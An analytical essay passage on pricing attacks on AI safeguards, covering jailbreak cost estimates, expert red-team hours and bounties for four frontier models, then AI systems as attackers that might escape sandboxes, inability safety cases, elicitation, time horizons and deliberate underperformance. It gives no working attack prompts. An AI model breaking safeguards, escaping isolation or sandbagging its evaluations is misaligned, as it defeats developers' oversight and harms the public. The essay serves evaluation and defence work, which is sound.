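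A real attacker needs one break rather than 63. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests random candidates one at a time and stops at the first universal break. It multiplies four quantities:

- The price of one attempt depends on the length of the texts and the company's usage fees.
- The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. The model attacker tries eight requests and drops any candidate that fails more than half of them. Survivors face 103 requests in all, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. If a tenth of the candidates survive, the average is 17.5 attempts each.
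- The number of candidates depends on how common universal breaks are. If 2% of candidates are universal, the attacker tests 50 on average.
- A correction raises the cost if the successful candidates are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer independent chances of success.

With invented values of $0.10 per attempt and a correction factor of 2, the cost would be 0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $175.

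The estimated cost ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Both ranges exclude biology because the random search found no universal break there. An attacker who skipped the quick screen and gave every candidate the full test would pay five to eleven times as much.

Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro under every set of assumptions the team tried. The ranking of domains by cost is less stable. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average ($24) but its most expensive by the second estimate ($206). The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

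### Why $14,000 is only a conditional bound

When every candidate fails, the formula divides by zero and the estimated cost is infinite. Timm and colleagues instead use a statistical bound, calculated the same way as for testers who spend 300 hours on a system without success. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of all such candidates work, and an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average to find one that works. They estimate that such a search would cost $14,200.

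This bound applies only if a universal break exists among the possible combinations. It is a bound on the average cost of searching at random, so an attacker who gets lucky, or who has an idea that isn't among the 67 building blocks, may pay much less. The figure is the same for both unbroken models and for biology in all four models, so it mostly reflects the amount of testing and can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

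The grading adds more uncertainty. AI graders decided whether each response gave real help. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, including a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a biological break that worked on every request would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. They cannot be entirely even, because ten expert-designed candidates passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of random breaks in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it looks.

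Other errors may instead have made the safeguards look easier to break than they were. The graders checked whether a response was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct, so some of the "successful" breaks may have produced instructions that would not work.

### What an expert adds to a random search

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. These are gains of 12-fold and 26-fold, though Timm and colleagues describe the gain as roughly tenfold. If every candidate cost the same to test, the average cost of a break would fall from $58 to about $5 for Grok 4.5 and from $278 to about $11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting the expert's time. The real saving would be smaller because more of the expert's candidates would go on to the expensive full test.

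A random search therefore estimates the cost for an attacker who does not know which building blocks work, and the true cost to break can be many times lower. But the random search did identify the weak spots. Its success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the expert success rates across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains. A cheap automated search may be good enough for comparing models.

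The expert also failed to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which somewhat strengthens that result, but the expert was one person using the same building blocks as the software. The team also excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because they were too expensive to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about its top two models.

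### Hours of expert work

AISI lets its experts adapt their attacks and records how long they take. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has found universal breaks in every system it has tested. These are the times its experts needed:

| Model | Domain | Expert time to a universal break |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading model | biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed leading model, released six months later | biological | over 7 hours |
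| GPT-5.5 | cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | cyber | often within hours |

The GPT-5.5 time comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the GPT-5.6 time comes from OpenAI's system card. The four rows do not form a trend, because companies usually defend biology more heavily than other domains.

The UK AI Security Institute describes the difference between the first two models as 40-fold, but this compares the effort to repeat an attack with the effort to invent one. The ten minutes for the first model were spent finding and applying a break that was already public, while the seven hours for the second were spent developing a new one. The figure still fairly describes what an attacker would have faced, since anyone could have used the public break on the first model.

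FAR.AI found no universal break for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found some in the cyber domain in every round of testing. AISI had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. OpenAI gave its testers the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on what the filters had detected. In earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI also supplied versions of its models with some guardrails removed and turned off certain protections on request.

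AISI's hours therefore probably understate an outsider's effort, while FAR.AI's bound may greatly overstate the cost for an attacker who adapts. At $200 an hour, even a 40-hour week of expert work would cost $8,000, well below $14,000. Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to block the specific breaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's automated search for universal breaks used over 700,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. With the best break it found, an attacker could complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the share fell to zero. AISI's experts nevertheless found breaks within hours, so even a large automated search can miss methods that people would try.

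OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate for the company's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, rather than the time needed to break its safeguards. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get one answer, up from 2.4. This is an improvement, but it does not give the cost of a universal break, which would work on most requests without repeated attempts.

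### Bounties for breaking safeguards

A company can also pay outsiders to try to break its safeguards. Anthropic ran an early bounty for its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months and that nobody succeeded. If every hour had the same chance of success, finding such a method would take at least 1,000 hours on average, with 95% confidence.

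The system in that test also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for about a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours in total trying to break it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal break, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

One universal break in 3,700 hours is consistent with an average of more than 1,000 hours per break. But AISI's experts needed only about seven hours for their harder biological target. The figures are not directly comparable, because the systems were different and AISI often has inside access, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on treating a volunteer's hour as equal to an expert's. Anthropic published the number of participants and their hours, which software makers rarely do, so readers can see how long people searched without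 anyone claiming the reward.

### Standards that assume a graded attacker

An attacker who steals a closed model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can remove its safeguards as easily as an open-weight model's. The cost of breaking those safeguards is therefore at most the cost of stealing the weights and retraining the model.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels for protecting weights, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. At the lowest level, a company should be able to stop an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The middle level covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The highest covers top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. As in the Common Criteria, the attacker is part of the definition. Each level is a judgement about what RAND's suggested protective measures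 should withstand, not a tested cost of breaking them.

ISO/IEC 25959, which would apply Common Criteria attack potential to AI models, is still a draft. Eight national standards bodies supported the project, which was approved in 2025. According to ICCC's abstract for a talk on 1 October 2026, the editors were still working on the attack scenarios. They have not announced how they will adapt the scores for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

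The existing general table would need changes because it would give a company credit for keeping its filters secret but not for making an attack take longer, if the attack still took less than a day. Both of AISI's biological breaks would score 0 for time, although one took 40 times as long as the other. An attack by an expert using only public information and an ordinary computer would score 6 in total, and the model would fail at every level. If the attack also required sensitive inside knowledge, such as unpublished details of the filters, the total would rise to 13 and the model could pass at AVA_VAN.2.

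*Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, went out for comment in May 2026. Its requirements for adversarial testing include a clause on what to assume about an attacker's knowledge.

### After somebody publishes a break

An attacker may be able to repeat a break of an AI model by copying some text, without the laboratory that repeating an attack on a smart card may require. One person can spend weeks finding a universal break, and once it is published, everyone else can use it for a few cents. The cost of finding a break is therefore a poor estimate of what most attackers will spend.

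Companies that run their own models can block known breaks. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public methods they collected because they expected companies to have blocked the exact originals. How quickly a company blocks a break matters as much as how hard the break is to find. Suppose somebody publishes a new universal break every 30 days and the company takes three days to block it. For a tenth of the time, attackers can break the safeguards with almost no effort or money, however long each break took to find.

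A break that isn't universal can also do damage. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged break limited to cyber requests led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. FAR.AI's price does not cover breaks that work on fewer than 75% of requests.

Attackers can also choose their target. If all four models on the leaderboard could help equally well with a project, an attacker would need to break only the cheapest one to break. Raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $1 million would then make no difference to an attacker who could break Grok 4.5 for $58. Open-weight models are even cheaper to misuse, and their makers cannot fix copies already downloaded. Strong safeguards on the most capable models still delay attackers who need those models' abilities, but only until a less protected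 model can give the same help.

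## When the attacker's capability is the thing being evaluated

Besides outsiders who break a model's safeguards to get its help, developers have to consider an AI system that might itself act against them, for instance by breaking out of the isolated computers they run it on. The system would then be the attacker, and developers would evaluate it to find out how capable an attacker it is.

### What a rating takes for granted

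When a manufacturer specifies an attacker in a Common Criteria security target, that attacker's capability stays the same however much the product improves. An AI system is both the product and the attacker, so an improvement that makes it more useful may also make it better at attacking. Its attack capability can also rise after the evaluation if somebody gives it better tools or trains it further.

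Evaluators also must be able to carry out the attack, or enough of it to estimate the rest, as they do with a smart card's key. They can't do this for an attack that none of them would think of. HAWK's expert reviewers, for example, missed the attack that Claude Mythos Preview later helped find.

A barrier rated in hours or dollars deters only attackers who are short of time or money. An AI system has no wages to pay, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A barrier that would take an expert 40 hours to break might take such a system a day, and several copies could try different approaches at once. But they would all need computing power, which the developer supplies. If the developer limits that supply and the system can't get more elsewhere, the system's effort is limited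 too.

An AI system's rating depends on its own performance, whereas safes are rated in laboratory tests that don't involve burglars. A model might deliberately underperform, although METR, in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), thought this unlikely for OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Two bounds that do not meet

Suppose a developer runs a model behind a barrier that testers estimate would take 40 expert-hours to break. Other testers give the model tasks that take experts various lengths of time, and the longest it completes takes an expert 10 hours. The model appears to be a factor of four too weak to break the barrier.

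Let K be the longest task the model could complete at its best. A success gives only a lower bound, so K ≥ 10. The barrier's rating comes from the lowest-effort attack its testers could find, so C\* ≤ 40. The developer needs K < C\* to be safe, but these two bounds don't establish that. For example, K could be 30 and C\* could be 20, in which case the model could break through.

In an ordinary product evaluation, only C\* is uncertain, because the security target fixes the attacker's level. Here the attacker's level is uncertain too, and poor testing of either one overstates security. A poor search for attacks makes the barrier look stronger than it is, and a poor test of the model underestimates its capability.

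Failures do put a limited upper bound on a model's success rate. METR runs each of its tasks six times. If a model failed every run on 30 tasks that take experts 40 hours each, it would have 180 failures, and its success rate would be below 1.7% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent. But a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason, and counting each task only once raises the bound to 9.5%. A model with a 9.5% chance of getting through each barrier would have a 63% chance of getting through at least one of ten different barriers. The bound also applies only to the model with the instructions, tools and computing budget that the testers gave it.

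### Arguing that a system is not capable enough

A safety case can supply the missing upper bound. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for an inability argument about cyber-attacks. An inability argument claims that a system could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

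The developer first lists ways the system could do unacceptable damage. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, somebody with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest of these attacks, because a model that can't help with them is unlikely to help with harder ones.

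The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and measures how well people at different skill levels do on them. If the non-expert using the model still performs below the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer concludes that the model does not raise the user to a higher class of attacker. Goemans and colleagues also want the model tested on its own, because a skilled user could build it into an agent that does better alone than the model does in conversation.

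This argument is strongest when the model fails easy tasks. The developer only needs to know that K is below a certain threshold, and a model that can't do an apprentice's work probably can't come close to doing an expert's. Every assumption in the argument is also explicit, so a critic can attack each one separately.

Goemans and colleagues list several ways the template could fail. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer could test the wrong ones. Evaluators may have a commercial reason to choose tasks the model does badly on, a conflict of interest like that of a laboratory whose customer wants a certificate. Nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch them.

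The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities instead. Doing so could show that a case is much weaker than it looks. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

The template covers people who use a model, and leaves systems that act by themselves to later research. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches another inability argument, but warns that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that in other industries a safety case lasts for a system's whole life, from early development to decommissioning. That matters here because inability can be temporary. By 2026 leading models had completed simulated network attacks from start to finish, so their developers could hardly argue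 that these models give a non-expert no significant help.

### What better elicitation adds

Every inability argument assumes the testers saw the model at its best. Elicitation is how testers try to make sure they did. For the most dangerous attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to improve the instructions, add tools such as a web browser, build software that lets the model work through many steps, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). Testers should continue until no known method would predictably bring a large gain.

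METR follows part of this procedure. Its staff try the model on a small practice set, choose the software that runs it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. After the main test, they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

Goemans and colleagues say these methods can improve performance "dramatically" but give no figures, so the developer in the example cannot tell whether a margin of four is large or small. If the testers' set-up brought out only a quarter of what the model could do, there is no margin left.

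Some figures exist on the related question of how much further training can add to the same starting point. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on both stages. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result.

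Evaluators rarely do training on that scale, so these gaps are not elicitation gaps in the strict sense. The scores also come from tests with different settings, and nobody can convert index points into expert-hours. But the gaps show that a model's starting point can support much more capability than one version built from it shows. A developer's next update, or a thief with a copy of the weights, could bring out more of that capability.

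### Capability in hours of human work

METR's time horizons express a model's capability in the same unit as the barrier's rating. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time each task takes a person, and the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

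The obvious comparison, a 10-hour horizon against a 40-hour barrier, is misleading because the horizon is not a limit. The usual curve gives the chance of completing a task of length t as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls. Suppose the model succeeds on half of all 10-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. Then β is 0.86, and its chance on a 40-hour task is 23%. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 93% of the time.

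Real attempts are less independent than that. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker get past only some barriers, and the developer doesn't know in advance whether its own barrier is one of them.

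Long horizons are also hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer with a 40-hour barrier could not have ruled out that the model's horizon already exceeded 40 hours. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

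ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time was robust but the horizons themselves were not. Applied to the model in the example, these results and METR's growth rate give:

| What changes | Model's horizon |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 hours |
| The human times are off by as much as people differ from one another | 4.3 to 23 hours |
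| The human times also reflect failed attempts | 12.8 to 14.7 hours |
| The horizon doubles twice, in 7.2 months | 40 hours |

In this example, measurement error alone would leave some margin, but progress in model capability would remove it in about seven months. The next model would therefore need a new evaluation and probably a stronger barrier.

Extrapolating the trend does not give a safe upper limit either. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at year-end was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she considered it much too conservative, and by November the best public models had reached about a working week. Published measurements also lag behind developers' unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the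 last well ahead of the company's strongest public model.

The hours used to rate the model may not be equivalent to the hours used to rate the barrier. METR's testers are skilled professionals, but they start each task without background knowledge, so METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need. If testers take twice as long as a specialist who knows the barrier, the 10-hour model is equivalent to only 5 specialist-hours. The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

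Some critics think the horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do outside tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a similar ratio applied to the model in the example, its 10-hour horizon would shrink to about 15 minutes.

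METR's update also found that models were weak at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. This weakness offers only limited reassurance to a developer defending a barrier, because models do best when they can check their own success automatically, and an attacker can often tell at once whether an exploit has worked.

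### Capability as a discount on an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest measuring how much a model reduces a human attacker's costs. They compare this with measuring inflation. Evaluators could track the price of a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians do for a basket of goods.

The team chose seven typical patterns of attack from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber-attacks. They then used incident records and experts' estimates to identify the stages that cost attackers the most. Evaluators would test how far a model reduces the cost of those stages by measuring its speed, its success rate, the skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. They would combine the results into a "cost differential score".

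An invented attack shows why the stages matter:

| Stage | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Finding a flaw and writing an exploit | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Working inside the network | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $21,000 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from one stage, which a single capability score would not show. Even a model that wrote exploits for free would save only another $8,000, so defenders should now concentrate on attackers who are already inside. The method also works with existing security ratings, because an owner can apply the discount to an earlier estimate of the cost to break the system.

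The first results came from an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are mainly illustrative. The scores also don't measure how much money or time solving a challenge would save an attacker, so evaluators still have to estimate that.

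An experiment can measure the time saved more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If that ratio carried over to security, an attack that took 40 hours with Opus 4.6 would take about 22 with Fable 5. That is a big assumption, because the study was a small pilot and its task did not involve hacking.

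A basket based on past attacks also leaves out attacks that were too expensive for anyone to try, which may be where AI makes the most difference. The measured saving is another lower bound, since a more skilful user might save more. The method is least useful for a system that acts by itself, because there is no human attacker whose costs the system can reduce, and the developer is already paying for the computation.

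### Giving the testers an advantage

Smart-card laboratories attack open samples, which have fewer protections than the chips a criminal would face. AI testers can give a model a similar advantage by removing its safeguards, fine-tuning it on the dangerous skill, showing it the barrier's source code, and allowing it ten times the computation of normal use. If the model still fails to break the barrier, it will probably also fail without that help.

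This method comes closer to an upper bound than the others because the developer tests a stronger attacker than the one it expects. Goemans and colleagues similarly recommend setting the danger threshold low enough that an unexpected gain in performance would not immediately make the model dangerous. In the example, the developer might require a stronger barrier once the model can complete 10-hour tasks, even though the current barrier is rated at 40 hours.

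It is hard to know how large an advantage is enough. Suppose the model completes 10-hour tasks normally and 25-hour tasks with all the extra help. The help increases task length by a factor of 2.5, but that figure reflects only the methods these testers knew about. Someone may later discover a better method, and Goemans and colleagues note that some groups have reasons to keep such discoveries to themselves. A government with a private collection of vulnerabilities could also fine-tune the model on better data than the testers have. ENISA assigns points for open samples, but these proposals have no equivalent for fine-tuning or extra computation.

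### Computing power as a stand-in

A limit based on resources would avoid the problem of elicitation. If a model's capability depended mainly on the computing power used to train it, regulators could count the training operations and infer that a small model was safe without testing it. The count does not depend on the testers' skill or the model's behaviour, and it would give an upper bound on capability if nobody could get more capability from the same number of operations.

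Kaplan's December 2026 post undermines this idea. He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that many of them took far fewer, according to 机器之心. A rule that required testing only above 10^26 operations would have exempted these models.

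A small-scale experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Patel and Han trained models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 methods and data could match the 2019 results with about a 44th of the computation. A fixed limit on computation would therefore have allowed steadily more capable models. The experiment used at most 10^19 operations, so the ratio may differ for the largest models.

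Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. This loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computation. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so the three Sonnet models could have nearly equal losses and different scores. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

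The relationship between loss and capability may not be stable either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years, but measures of capability did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures and to give independent evaluators access to its internal work. Those measures include tests of the finished models, which again depend on elicitation.

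### How far the comparison holds

Developers already act as if capability tests can support a safety claim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which companies specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, then use test results to decide whether to develop or release a model. Rodriguez and colleagues treat AI as changing the price of an attack, which fits into the older economics of security. Their argument works well for attacks by humans who use AI as a tool, because those attackers still have budgets and still do part of the work.

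Goemans and colleagues take a more limited position. They chose the inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers of current systems largely rely on it. By definition, it applies only while a system is incapable of the harm. They mention two alternative arguments, that safeguards prevent the harm or that the system consistently behaves well. After testing GPT-5, METR said that extending its approach to much stronger models would take considerable work. The evidence from 2026 supports the more limited position. An inability argument works when a model fails easy tasks by a wide margin, but the leading models now complete tasks longer than most of the ones METR had timed humans on.

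Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. If so, a safety margin such as "four times too weak" has no clear meaning. The Common Criteria points have the same defect, but evaluators can at least compare a product's rating with what happens when somebody attacks it. The objection matters less if a developer claims only that a model failed a particular set of tasks. The developer still has to show that the model would fail with better elicitation, and against a barrier that the tasks may not resemble.
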